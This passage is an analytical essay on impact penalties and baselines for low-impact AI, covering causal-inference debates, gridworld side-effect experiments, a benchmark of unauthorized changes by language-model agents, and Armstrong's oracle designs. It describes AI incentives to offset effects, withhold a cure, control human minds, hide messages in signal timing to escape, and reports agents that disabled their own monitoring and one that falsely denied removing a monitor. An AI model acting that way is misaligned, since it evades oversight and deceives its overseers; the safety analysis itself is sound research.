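Spirtes and Scheines list several ways to answer the question of what medium cholesterol does. One can report the whole range, put prior probabilities on the underlying causes, or reply "can't tell". One can also give a single number without warning, which they call misleading. A randomized trial would produce that kind of answer, because it has to use a particular drug and its results would not show that another drug would have done the opposite.

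Using a reference distribution is equivalent to the answer that uses prior probabilities. In the imaginary population, about 73% of people with a medium total have high LDL and the rest have high HDL, so their average risk is 0.61, but neither way of setting the total to medium gives that risk. An average over methods can likewise describe a world that no method would produce, and a penalty based on averages would then push the AI toward that world.

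Spirtes and Scheines also describe a case where the ambiguity doesn't matter. If the risk of heart disease depended only on total cholesterol, every way of setting the total to medium would have the same effect on that risk, which they call a determinate effect. The effect on another disease that depends on HDL alone would still be indeterminate. This suggests a rule for goals that needs no weights, which is to exempt the consequences that all ways of reaching the goal share and penalize everything else. In the car example, however, the rule exempts almost nothing, because an imaginative enough AI can find a way to paint a car without its owner ever noticing. Designers then have to exempt the consequences that most ways share, and they need weights again to define "most".

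### How much detail a goal needs

Another approach is to describe the method in so much detail that only one world fits. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) explains why epidemiologists want this detail. In their example, Zeus gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40 because someone cuts his exercise, and he dies of a heart attack at 49. In a parallel universe, he gains the same weight by eating more and has no fatal heart attack before 50. The description "a weight gain of 20 kilograms" is therefore too vague to determine the effect on his survival. Hernán and Taubman made the same point about obesity in 2008, in a passage quoted in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*. Nobody knows how each person in an observational study reached a body mass index of 20, so they considered the outcome at that index too vague to compare with anything.

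For a question about exercise, Hernán and Robins would specify the type, duration, frequency and intensity, and what the person would otherwise do with the time. They would not specify whether somebody runs clockwise or counterclockwise around the park, because experts agree that it makes no difference. The description only has to be precise enough that no meaningful vagueness remains. They say we don't know when a description is that precise. Experts can agree that it is, but later research may prove them wrong. Even a careful protocol can leave out something important. Two of their imaginary trials follow the same protocol in identical populations but get very different death rates, because only one gives the high-risk patients to the experienced surgeons.

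They also note that the amount of detail needed depends on the outcome. If the question is whether employers reject obese applicants after seeing a photograph, how the applicants gained the weight may not matter. Similarly, "all cars are pink" may be precise enough to predict whether owners will notice, but not nearly precise enough to predict what happens to the biosphere.

The designers of a cancer AI could follow this advice and assume a particular kind of drug, which a university develops through ordinary trials over ten years and sells at ordinary prices. This would make the baseline reasonably well defined. But Hernán and Robins point out that once we specify the interventions in detail, we are studying their effect rather than the effect of obesity. The AI would likewise be comparing its effects with those of that particular drug, so a cheap vaccine would count as a deviation. The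 designers would also have to describe a cure before the AI had found one.

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, rejects the demand for detail. He takes setting obesity to a level x to mean making the smallest change that produces x, as if nature altered the body directly and left diet, exercise and everything else alone. That change has a definite effect even if no doctor could make it. Similarly, nobody can change a tyre's pressure without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas, yet people talk sensibly about the effect of tyre pressure on how bumpy the road feels. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects to the same demand on practical grounds, because it would stop epidemiologists from studying states such as high blood pressure as causes, which they have long done successfully.

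Pearl's definition suggests a baseline without weights. In it, every car turns pink, nothing else changes directly, and the AI predicts how people react. Using replicators would produce a world far from this baseline, because the biosphere survives in the baseline, while using ordinary paint would produce one fairly close to it. But the AI can never quite match the baseline, because it has to use some method. Total variation ignores the size of a change, so a predictable rise in paint sales would be enough to give spray paint a penalty of 1, the same as replicators. Designers would need a measure that accounts for size, such as the one from Naiff and Goel.

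The approach also needs a goal with only one reading. Pearl accepts that an instruction such as "paint the wall red or blue" gives a range of values instead of one. "Nobody has cancer" is similar because it means "cured or dead". The designers could change it to "every patient is alive and free of tumours", which would rule out the patients' deaths, but they would have to notice every such ambiguity themselves.

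### Averaging over versions of a treatment

Some epidemiologists accept that a treatment comes in several versions and average over them. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, give the example of surgery by surgeons of differing skill. The average outcome matters to a patient who can't choose the surgeon and to a health service that can't send everyone to the best one. VanderWeele and Hernan define effects by assigning the versions according to a distribution chosen in advance. A reference distribution does the same with the ways of reaching a goal.

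They also show that a sensible goal can have more than one natural distribution. Taubman and colleagues asked how much heart disease there would be if everybody exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. In both of the study's scenarios, people who already did so kept their habits. Everyone else either exercised for exactly 30 minutes or was assigned a duration drawn at random from similar people who already exercised at least that much. For the pink cars, designers could similarly assume the least change that makes each car pink, or copy the methods of people who already own pink cars, and the words "all cars are pink" don't specify which.

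According to VanderWeele and Hernan, a claim that one treatment is better than another on average always depends on how people currently assign the versions of each treatment. An excellent version may hardly affect the average because few patients receive it. A reference distribution based on current practice has the same bias toward whatever is common, so a new paint with no toxic fumes would be further from the baseline than the toxic paint everybody uses.

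### Shutting down a nuclear plant

Yudkowsky raised a sharper case of this problem, in which an operator asks an AI to shut down a nuclear plant. The operator wants the AI to prevent a release of radioactivity, not to produce the typical consequences of a shutdown. Suppose that 5% of ordinary shutdowns cause a leak, a figure much too high for real plants. The reference distribution then gives a leak a probability of 0.05. An AI that shuts the plant down perfectly gives a leak a probability of zero and receives a penalty of 0.05, while an AI that lets the plant leak 5% of the time receives no penalty.

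If μ is 1,000, as in the stock example, and a successful shutdown is worth 1, the AI would shut the plant down only if it could keep the probability of a leak between 4.9% and 5.1%. Otherwise it would do better to stay idle. The car example has the same problem. If the variables record only whether owners notice and whether the biosphere survives, an AI that always sprays has a penalty of 0.001, so at this μ it scores zero. An AI that sprays 999 times out of 1,000 and releases replicators once matches the reference distribution exactly and scores 1.

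Pearl's minimal intervention gives the right result for the plant. It stops the reactor and changes nothing else directly, so the baseline contains no leak and the perfect shutdown matches it.

Designers who want to keep the weights could try a one-sided penalty, which counts only outcomes that the AI makes more likely than they are in the reference distribution. Applied to every outcome, this changes nothing. Write p for the AI's probabilities and q for the reference probabilities. Since both add up to 1, the total excess must equal the total shortfall, and each equals the total variation distance:

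$$\sum_w \max(0,\, p_w - q_w) = \sum_w \max(0,\, q_w - p_w) = d(p,q)$$

For the perfect shutdown, "no leak" has an excess of 0.05, so the penalty is still 0.05. The one-sided penalty helps only if it applies to leaks alone:

| Chance of a leak with the AI | Two-sided penalty | Penalty on extra leaks | Penalty on missing leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

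The last two columns use the same formula with the sign reversed. The designers can't work out which to use from the statistics of past shutdowns, so somebody has to tell the AI that leaks are bad. Even then, the AI gains nothing by reducing the risk below 5%, so it may not choose a safer shutdown if that takes more effort.

Some existing impact measures choose which direction of change to penalize without using a list of bad outcomes. Naiff and Goel compare relative reachability, which penalizes the agent only for losing the ability to reach various states of the world, with attainable utility, which penalizes both gains and losses in its ability to pursue a set of goals. A leak that makes a valley uninhabitable removes options, so a penalty on lost options might catch it. But these measures count the agent's own options, and an AI that radiation doesn't harm may lose very few of them. Naiff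 and Goel also warn that relative reachability leaves the agent free to gain power, and that a powerful enough agent could act drastically while keeping all its options open.

### Whether the value judgements come back

Anyone can count how many pink cars in a reference distribution have vinyl wraps, or how many shutdowns leaked, without making a value judgment. But frequency is a poor guide to harm. If 4% of pink cars had a harmless wrap and 5% of shutdowns leaked, any cut-off for what counts as typical that allowed the wrap would also allow the leak. To allow the wrap and forbid the leak, the designers have to use what they know about radiation and vinyl, and about what people want in each case.

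Choosing the variables involves similar judgements. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI whose actions push the Earth very slightly off balance. Over a billion years, this moves the planets far from where they would have been. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing every human being is trivial in comparison. Naiff and Goel conclude that a measure of impact has to draw on what people care about.

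They still expect this to be easier than teaching an AI human values in full. The designers can be careless about variables that nobody values for their own sake, as long as a large change in them comes with a change in something that matters. The moon's disappearance, for example, would also affect things people care about. The designers can also overestimate impacts to be safe, since this only makes the AI somewhat less useful. And people may agree about impact even when they disagree about value. In Naiff and Goel's example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a major event. If people disagree about the size of an impact, the AI can use the highest estimate.

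This is a reasonable argument for a two-sided measure, which depends only on the size of a change. The nuclear plant needs a one-sided measure, which also depends on the direction, and Gandhi and Hitler would not have agreed on which direction is worse. Nearly everyone agrees that radioactive leaks are bad, so designers could settle that case. They would have a harder time with changes in birth rates or land prices, where a gain for some people is a loss for others.

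Yudkowsky thought that an impact measure could be useful even if it couldn't tell good consequences from bad. The operators may want to allow only a few consequences of a cancer cure, such as people feeling healthier and a larger population using more resources. They could exempt those by name and have the AI minimize the rest. Or the AI could list the effects of its plan in order of size and ask about the largest ones before it acted. Replicating paint would presumably be near the top of the list. The operators would still make the value judgements, but only about the plan being considered.

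### Learning which changes matter

Christiano proposed leaving the measure of impact to the AI, which would learn to predict which changes a person would call problematic and avoid them. Nobody would have to list the forbidden changes. An AI that predicted badly would treat many changes as possibly problematic, and Christiano hoped that a suitable response to this uncertainty would keep it safe.

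The main argument concerns an AI that can learn the idea of a big change but not the more complicated idea of an important one. If 1% of big changes are important, the AI can at least give each big change a 1% chance of being important. A competent learner should predict no worse than that, so Christiano expected it to behave at least as well as an AI that had first been taught a measure of size. Christiano also doubted that low impact would ever have a clean definition. Learning had a better record than working things out by hand and would fit more easily into existing AI systems.

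Yudkowsky replied that the teaching might fail, and that human attention is limited. Ten checkers might each manage 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day before getting sloppy. If the AI notices a catastrophic effect but ranks it as the thousandth most worrying item, nobody will look at it. He expected that any detector sensitive enough to catch the disasters would also raise a huge number of false alarms, because the AI would lack the knowledge to tell the disasters from harmless effects.

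Christiano's own figure illustrates the problem. Suppose a plan involves 10,000 big changes, of which 100 are important, and the AI can do no better than give each a 1% chance of being important. The checkers review 440 changes a day and can expect to find four or five important ones on the first day. If the AI has to wait until they finish, the plan is delayed by 23 days, which is negligible for a cancer cure. If it may start after one day, about 95 important changes go ahead unchecked. So the guarantee that a learner predicts no worse than the 1% rule is useful only if the AI has to wait for the checks or learns to predict much better than the rule.

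Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most about how a learned idea of low impact would carry over to new plans. Christiano worried mainly about moving from a weak AI with simple plans to a smarter one, whose plans might partly be selected for seeming low impact. Yudkowsky compared a learned detector to an image classifier that the right pattern of static can fool, and feared that it would fail the next time the AI's options expanded. If low impact has a simple core, designers who understood it could check what the AI had learned. Yudkowsky's position therefore depends on there being such a core, and the examples of the pink cars and the nuclear plant give some reason to doubt that there is one.

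The exchange predates today's language models, which have made Christiano's route much easier to try. In 2023, Naiff and Goel suggested training a model on human ratings of impact after it had learned how the world works, perhaps as a separate classifier, so that further changes to its world model wouldn't distort its concept of impact. They saw ChatGPT's refusals as a crude version of this, and noted that users kept finding ways around them. They also warned that a model might learn to manipulate the check, and called for studies of how often this happens. Replicating paint would be a fair test. A classifier trained on spray cans and vinyl wraps would have to flag it the first time it appeared in a plan, even under the name "pink paint".

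## Which effects the comparison removes and which it still penalizes

Suppose the designers of an AI built to cure cancer have chosen a baseline, and the AI finds a drug that works. The drug changes the world in many ways, and which changes count against the AI depends on what the designers hold fixed in the comparison.

In the message version, the AI sends the drug recipe over the wire, and in the baseline a gas types the same recipe. In the success version, a human researcher stands in for the AI in the box, and success is announced if cancer deaths have fallen by 90% within ten years. In the baseline for the goal-state version, the AI is off and a university has cured every patient with a drug that took ten years of ordinary trials.

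| Effect | Inaction baseline | Same message | Same success | Same goal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients live longer | Penalized | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Patients notice that they are cured | Penalized | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Hospitals lose income | Penalized | Exempt | Exempt if typical of the researcher's successes | Exempt if the university's drug costs them as much |
| News that an AI found the cure | Penalized | Exempt while the room stays sealed | Exempt while the box stays sealed | Penalized |
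| The cure comes years earlier | Penalized | Exempt | Penalized if unusually early for the researcher | Penalized |
| Resources used to find the cure | Penalized | Penalized | Penalized if they differ from the researcher's | Penalized if they differ from the university's |
| Harm from the drug itself | Penalized | Exempt | Penalized if unusual among the researcher's successes | Penalized if unusual for the university's drug |
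| Copies of the AI on other computers | Penalized | Penalized | Penalized | Penalized |

The message version exempts the most, because everything that follows from the recipe, including any harm the drug does, also happens in the baseline. The other two versions penalize such harm only if it is unusual. If the AI's drug blinds one patient in a hundred and the university's drug blinds one in a thousand, they penalize the AI for the difference.

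Whether the comparison removes the public reaction to who found the cure depends on the version. With the sealed room, the reaction cancels out, but in the goal-state version, people credit the university. All the investment, laws and newspaper articles that follow an AI's cure for cancer then count as side effects, and the AI could avoid them by secretly giving its results to a university and letting the staff publish them.

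Timing causes a similar problem. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, so an AI that cures it in one year instead of ten could leave about 90 million people alive who die in the baseline. The AI would incur a smaller penalty by withholding the cure for nine years. The message version doesn't create this incentive, because the gas types the recipe at the same moment the AI would have sent it. Designers of the goal-state version could make the university's cure arrive earlier, but they would then have to imagine a university that doesn't need trials.

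Copies of the AI count against it in every column because none of these baselines contains a running AI.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

The most closely related experiments used gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms divided into squares. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna and colleagues compared the inaction baseline, the stepwise inaction baseline and the room's starting state. They combined each baseline with several distance measures, including relative reachability.

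In Krakovna and colleagues' vase task, a vase rides a conveyor belt and breaks when it falls off the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and each episode lasts 20 steps. The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and the researchers tuned the weight of each penalty for the best performance.

Under the inaction baseline, five of the eight penalties tested still led the agent to take the vase off, collect the points and put it back. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so an intact vase adds to the penalty at every later step. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, so the penalty caused the problem. Two other penalties avoided the problem only because they ignored any change the agent could reverse, including the rescue. The remaining one gave mixed results. Under the stepwise baseline, all eight penalties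 produced the desired behaviour.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) isolated the effect of the baseline more cleanly. It introduced the attainable utility measure, and its experiments used 30 randomly generated rewards as the agent's other goals. Five gridworlds tested whether the agent would push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. With the stepwise baseline, the agent did none of these. With the inaction baseline and everything else unchanged, it failed only the vase task.

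The stepwise baseline still penalizes success. In the paper, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, so the agent can no longer collect any of the other rewards and incurs the full penalty. A goal worth 1 is therefore worth 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. At the usual λ of 0.67, the agent keeps a third of its reward, and if λ is above 1, it never finishes the task. A goal-achieved baseline, in which the episode had ended for some other reason, would remove this penalty.

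### Adding a goal-achieved baseline to the vase task

None of these experiments included a goal-achieved baseline. The 2023 review by Naiff and Goel considers three baselines: the initial state, inaction from the start, and inaction from the present moment onwards. The vase task would be a good first test because its goal-achieved baseline is easy to describe: somebody else takes the vase off the belt.

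In a simplified version, the vase breaks at step 6 if nobody touches it, and at step 8 if the agent rescues it and puts it back. Under the inaction and goal-achieved baselines, the penalty is one point for each step at which the vase is intact in one world and broken in the other. Under the stepwise baseline, it is one point for each action that changes whether the vase will eventually break.

| What the agent does | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline | Somebody else rescues the vase |
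|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescues the vase and leaves it | 35 | 49 | 50 |
| Rescues the vase and puts it back | 48 | 48 | 37 |

As in the cancer example, an idle agent is compared with a world where nobody achieved the goal. Under the inaction baseline, putting the vase back scores 13 points higher than only rescuing it, because it shortens the mismatch from 15 steps to 2. Under the stepwise baseline, only rescuing the vase scores higher, but the rescue is still penalized. The goal-achieved baseline gives no penalty for the rescue and penalizes putting the vase back for the 13 steps during which it lies broken.

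This shows only that the formula ranks the plans correctly when the designers supply the right baseline. A real test would have to show that an agent can learn what the world looks like after a vase is rescued, even if the agent has never seen anyone else rescue one.

### What the stepwise baseline costs

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes an agent that opens its front door to go shopping, letting in a wind that will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent has no reason to close the door again. It receives a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, because it can foresee the breakage. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the total penalty is the same whether or not the agent closes the door.

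Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend going back to a baseline of inaction from the start of the episode, and relying on the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. Designers would reward every state in which the vase is intact, perhaps with one point per step in the simplified task, rather than the act of taking it off the belt. Saving the vase then earns 15 extra points and adds 15 steps of penalty, so the agent will save it and leave it alone only if the penalty per step is less than one point. This limits how heavily designers can penalize everything else. A goal-achieved baseline has no such limit, because an intact vase adds nothing to the penalty.

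Rewarding the state also wouldn't stop the murderous plan in the cancer example, because the AI would still be rewarded for every day without cancer while the killings went on.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* proposes and tests a method that rewards an agent for remaining able to do other tasks that it could have done after doing nothing. Agents using the exact version of the method avoided every side effect in the tasks small enough to run it. In the largest task, collecting three coins from among three boxes, the exact version ran out of memory. Agents using a neural-network approximation caused about one side effect per episode in that task, compared with three for agents without the extra reward. The method might scale, but the tasks are all small puzzles, and none tests for offsetting.

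Doing nothing can also be a dangerous default. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it stops steering at any moment, the car crashes, so the stepwise baseline always includes a crash. The agent is then not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A baseline where a competent human drives the car to the same destination would solve this, because the coffee would stay in the cup and the agent would be penalized for spilling it.

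Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans over a limited period and compares its plan with doing nothing from the start of that period. It would then have a reason to close the door before leaving, but not to undo something it did years ago. They argue that undoing old changes is more dangerous because people may have made decisions based on those changes. For a cancer cure, the period would have to be short, since patients start making plans as soon as they recover.

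### Side effects of language-model agents

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured the side effects of 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes that the user had authorized, and a program counted any other change as a side effect. For example, if a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage and the agent also comments on an internal ticket about it, the comment is a side effect.

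Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. Many of these violations came from ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward an email when two emails match the description. Any change made before asking for clarification counted as a violation. Without the ambiguous tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%. Across all runs, the rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Newer models have come out since, so these rates may be out of date.

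The list of authorized changes is close to a goal-achieved baseline. Making only those changes to the original mailbox and calendar produces a world where the task is complete and nothing else is different. But the benchmark compares individual changes instead of final worlds, so a later change can't offset an earlier one. An agent that cancels the wrong meeting and then restores it has made two unauthorized changes, even though the calendar looks the same as before.

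This works because an office task has a short list of permitted changes. Nobody could write such a list for a cancer cure, and the benchmark also doesn't measure what people do after they read their email. Even for office tasks, people don't always agree on which changes belong. When three annotators reviewed a sample of changes, they reached a clear majority on 78, which matched the program's classification in 72 cases, but they reached no majority on some others.

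The benchmark only grades behaviour, so it doesn't show how an agent would respond to a penalty. The closest it comes is a trial in which the researchers told three models to ask for confirmation. This reduced unauthorized changes by 52 to 71%, but it also lowered the task completion rate by 13 to 17 percentage points.

### Agents that disabled their monitoring

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents from October 2026. An agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages while searching a Slack history as a reason to suppress the alerts. Another agent was migrating a program and removed the program's connection to a monitoring system to match a reference implementation, then told the user that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI suggested that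 this might be "benign" over-persistence, but did not have a satisfying explanation.

ABC News doesn't mention an impact penalty, but the incidents are useful for comparing the baselines. In the repair case, the program is still broken and the alerts are on in the inaction baseline, so both the repair and the missing alerts count as impact. If a human engineer does the repair in the baseline, the program works and the alerts presumably stay on, so only the missing alerts count.

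The migration is a harder case because its goal has two readings. If the goal is "the program runs on the new system", an engineer would probably have kept the monitor, so removing it adds to the penalty. If the goal is "the program matches the reference implementation", the baseline has no monitor, so keeping it adds to the penalty and removing it does not.

The penalty can also favor the false denial. Suppose the designers choose the baseline where the monitor stays, and the penalty measures the user's beliefs, among other variables. In that baseline, the user believes that the monitor is running. The penalty would discourage the agent from removing the monitor, but if the agent removed it anyway, lying would then lead to a smaller penalty than confessing. This is because a lie brings the user's belief back in line with the baseline, while a confession moves it further away.

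### Keeping everything else the same

A goal-achieved baseline changes which world the AI should match, but the AI still gains by matching it in every other respect. Krakovna and colleagues gave a small example of this pressure to match the baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer and the agent can reach its goal without touching the dish. When the baseline was the restaurant's starting state, agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties took the dish away so that nobody could eat it. An inaction baseline prevents this because the customer eats the sushi in that baseline too, and a goal-achieved baseline would prevent it for the same reason.

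Yudkowsky described the same pressure in a superintelligent AI. It might alter its programmers' minds so that they behave as if it had done nothing, or spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies on its expected course. With a goal-achieved baseline, it would instead keep the world on the course it would have taken if something else had achieved the goal. For instance, if the programmers would abandon their project after a university found the cure first, an AI that found the cure itself would gain by persuading them to abandon it.

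Small differences between the AI's cure and the baseline's cure create the same incentive to offset, on a smaller scale. If hospitals lose less income from the AI's pill than they would have from the university's drug, the AI can reduce its penalty by making them lose money in some other way.

Chaotic systems make it harder to say what matching the baseline means. The weather is so sensitive to small disturbances that almost anything the AI does will eventually change it. Yudkowsky pointed out that if every action already has the maximum effect on the weather, the AI would incur no extra penalty for steering a hurricane. It might also build a weather-control system to keep its later actions from disturbing the weather.

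Armstrong and Levinstein compare probabilities, so accidental changes in the weather add little to the penalty, but deliberate changes still count. If a city has a 1% chance of a hurricane in a given year and the AI steers one there with a 90% chance of success, the probability rises by 0.89, which increases the penalty.

Comparing probabilities also removes the incentive to control the weather, which some measures of distance would create. One such measure is the expected size of the change in a variable such as next year's rainfall, which varies randomly around an average. If the AI leaves the rain alone, its world and the baseline each get an independent random amount, and if rainfall is normally distributed, the expected gap between them is about 1.13 standard deviations. If the AI fixes the rainfall at exactly the average, the expected gap drops to 0.80 standard deviations, so this measure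 would reward the AI for controlling the rain. The total variation distance, which compares probabilities, would penalize it instead, because the distance is zero if the AI leaves the rain alone and close to 1 if the AI fixes it.

This is a drawback of Naiff and Goel's measure, which takes the expected size of the largest change. Designers who want a measure that accounts for size would have to compare the distributions directly instead of averaging the gaps between randomly chosen worlds.

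Yudkowsky worried that counting only foreseeable effects might let an AI release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Whether it would depends on what the penalty measures. Suppose the poison kills 1,000 random people in a city of ten million. Each person's chance of dying rises by only one in ten thousand, so a penalty based on the largest change for any one person would be tiny. But if the yearly death toll normally varies by about 200 either way, 1,000 extra deaths would bring the total variation distance for the toll close to 1. A penalty based on that distance would be large even if the AI couldn't predict who would die.

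Comparing probabilities can fail to penalize an agent for damage it causes, as an appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* shows. In its example, a person walks into a room 10% of the time and knocks over a vase. An agent could stop this person every time and break the vase itself on a random 10% of occasions. The vase would break as often as before, so a penalty that considers only the vase would be zero. Krakovna and colleagues would prefer to compare the agent's actions with what would otherwise have happened on that particular occasion, but they are unsure how to do this outside a simulation. In a chaotic world, the comparison may not even be well defined.

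### Venus and baselines out of reach

In 2017, after a conversation with Krakovna, Armstrong distinguished between an AI with low impact and an AI with low side effects. Both can use a weighted sum of deviations from a baseline, but they need different weights. Suppose Venus warms by one degree while the AI is working on a cure for cancer. This hardly matters for an AI that tries to avoid harmful side effects, because people would gladly accept slightly different weather on Venus in exchange for a cure. But it is a disaster for a low-impact AI, because only an immensely powerful AI could change the temperature of another planet, so the restrictions on the AI must have failed.

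Goal-achieved baselines can still use Venus's temperature as an alarm. No ordinary cure for cancer affects Venus, so its temperature is the same in the world where something else cures cancer as in the world where the AI is off. Designers can therefore give it as much weight as they like.

Armstrong's other distinction, between baselines an AI can reach and ones it may not be able to, raises a bigger problem for baselines in which something else achieves the goal. An AI can match an inaction baseline exactly by doing nothing. But it may be unable to reach a baseline with no cancer and no terrible side effects, and then it has to trade one deviation against another. In Armstrong's example, an AI takes control of everybody's brains. This adds a few deviations, such as metal in people's heads, but lets the AI direct human behaviour so that everything else matches the baseline.

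Suppose the measured variables include 1,000 facts about how people behave, such as what they buy and where they travel. An honest cure differs slightly from the baseline's cure and moves each of these by 0.1 units, so its total distance is 100. An AI that controls people's brains adds 10 units for the metal and reduces the rest to zero. If a cure is worth 100, the scores at different penalty weights are:

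| Penalty weight μ | Do nothing | Honest cure | Cure and control people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 95 |
| 2 | 0 | −100 | 80 |
| 15 | 0 | −1,400 | −50 |

The AI doesn't choose the honest cure at any value of μ. A larger μ eventually makes the AI stay idle, but it rules out the honest cure long before it rules out mind control.

How serious this problem is depends on what the designers hold fixed. In the message version, the AI can match the baseline by sending the recipe and doing nothing else, so it faces no trade-off. In the success version, it may have to reproduce the stand-in's luck, as with the market booms. The goal-state version is the most vulnerable, because the AI has to use some method, and that method will rarely be exactly the one in the baseline.

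Designers could give less weight to variables that differ from one acceptable cure to another. If they cut the weight of the 1,000 behavioural variables to a hundredth of its original value, the honest cure would be 1 unit from the baseline and mind control would still be 10, so the honest cure would receive the smaller penalty. But the penalty would then hardly respond to changes in how people live, including harmful ones.

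## How harm can pass through the exempted message, the goal or a backup agent

When designers exempt the AI's message from the penalty, they also exempt any harm the message does. In the comments on *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong accepted that the AI might use the wire to "just take over in the traditional way".

### Coordinates that save the Earth and do something else

One commenter suggested that the AI in the comet example could aim the laser slightly differently. The shot would shrink the comet and change its path, saving most of humanity but destroying one city. In the baseline, the gas types the same coordinates, so the same city is destroyed. The expected ratio is therefore 1, as it is for a clean shot, and only the task score u can distinguish the two shots.

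Armstrong replied that an AI with the goal of saving all humans would gain nothing by destroying a city. In a separate comment, a reader said they had met people who could argue lucidly for destroying a particular city, partly on the grounds that this would make human extinction less likely later. An AI that counts future lives might agree with them. Safety therefore depends on the crude goal for anything the message does, even though the penalty was meant to make crude goals safe.

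Another commenter imagined the AI sending coordinates that would cause the comet to break into a dense cloud of dust around the Earth. The dust would stop light carrying images of the Earth from escaping into space, where the hypothetical investigator might find it fifty years later. This would revive the objection that an AI could run amok for 49 years, because it would have to restore only the Earth before the deadline. The message carries no penalty, and it also reduces the penalty for the AI's other activities. Starting the search an hour after the AI ran would leave much less time for this. Armstrong had chosen fifty years so that every trace of what happened inside the room would be gone, and thought an earlier search would require destroying the room more thoroughly.

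The AI could also encode a second message by varying the lengths of the pulses on the wire, as a commenter warned. If it can choose any millisecond within one second to send its 20-bit coordinates, the timing adds about 10 bits. Designers could prevent this by having a simple device record the digits and resend them at fixed times.

### How long a message can safely be

A shorter message gives the AI fewer futures to choose from. Suppose, for illustration, that one message in a billion would start a disaster. There are about a million 20-bit messages, so the chance that any of them is dangerous is about 0.1%. With 30 bits, we should expect about one dangerous message, and with 40 bits about 1,100. Their rarity offers little protection, because a superintelligent AI with a reason to send one would search for it.

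The recipient of the message also matters. A person who reads a page of text can do anything the text persuades them to do, while a laser can only point somewhere.

The message must still be long enough to be useful. If the designers allow so few coordinates that none of them hits the comet, the AI can only send a useless one. The comet then destroys everything, including all the evidence, and the penalty stays at its minimum. For some tasks, the shortest useful answer may be longer than the shortest dangerous one, so any limit that allows a useful answer also allows a dangerous one. A commenter gave the example of asking an AI to build a second AI that shares human values. Even "how do we build a laser on the moon and aim it within 12 months?" might be such a task.

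One commenter suggested that the safest useful channel would be a single bit, which the AI could use to approve or reject plans that people had written. The commenter thought the most dangerous plan to submit would be the design of another AI, because the first AI might approve one that shared its goal but had no impact penalty. Each use also gives the AI one more bit of influence, and nobody knows how many bits it would need to escape. The commenter tentatively proposed asking the AI only hard problems with a unique solution that people can check, so that it could not hide a message in its choice among correct answers.

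### Two oracles that limit what an answer can do

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose two ways to make an oracle's output channel safer. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. They assume a worst case in which at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, the oracle knows which one, and nothing else would earn it as much reward.

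Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only if nobody reads its answer. With a small probability, an erasure event E hides the answer from everybody. An automatic system then waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the designers shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read what it wrote. For a quantity F and an answer o, the reward is:

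$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

I<sub>E</sub> is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule, such as minus the squared error, under which the oracle scores best by giving its honest average estimate. The oracle gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it can earn no reward when anyone reads its answer.

This would work quite well for the comet example. The designers would ask where the comet will be when the laser fires, and after an erasure they would check the answer with a telescope. The oracle would have no reason to prefer a shot that destroys a city, since it is scored only on the accuracy of the position. But if the erasure probability is one in a thousand, there is the same chance that nobody gets the coordinates.

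The designers give up any question for which an automatic system can't check the oracle's answer in a world where nobody reads it. Asking whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody would test that treatment after the answer was erased. The oracle's answer also describes that world, which may differ from the one its readers live in.

Armstrong and O'Rourke show this with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody reads the prediction, each company earns between 0 and 25 units. If people do read it, the company earns 70% of what it would have earned plus 60% of the predicted figure, so a company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 when people read a prediction of 6. The network's error on unread predictions fell to zero during training, but its error on published ones did not. Even an oracle whose unread predictions were perfect would have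 an average squared error of about 19 on published ones under the simulation's rules.

The low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list of answers that the designers believe to be safe. People always read its answer, so it can take questions whose answers are hard to check automatically. For example, the designers could ask which of several research projects to fund, then fund both its choice and a random one, and reward it according to how much better its choice turns out. But the oracle can't give an answer that the designers didn't think of. A cancer researcher would have to list the possible cures in advance and know that none of them was dangerous. The oracle can also make its answer come true, as when investors buy a stock because the oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions for which publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

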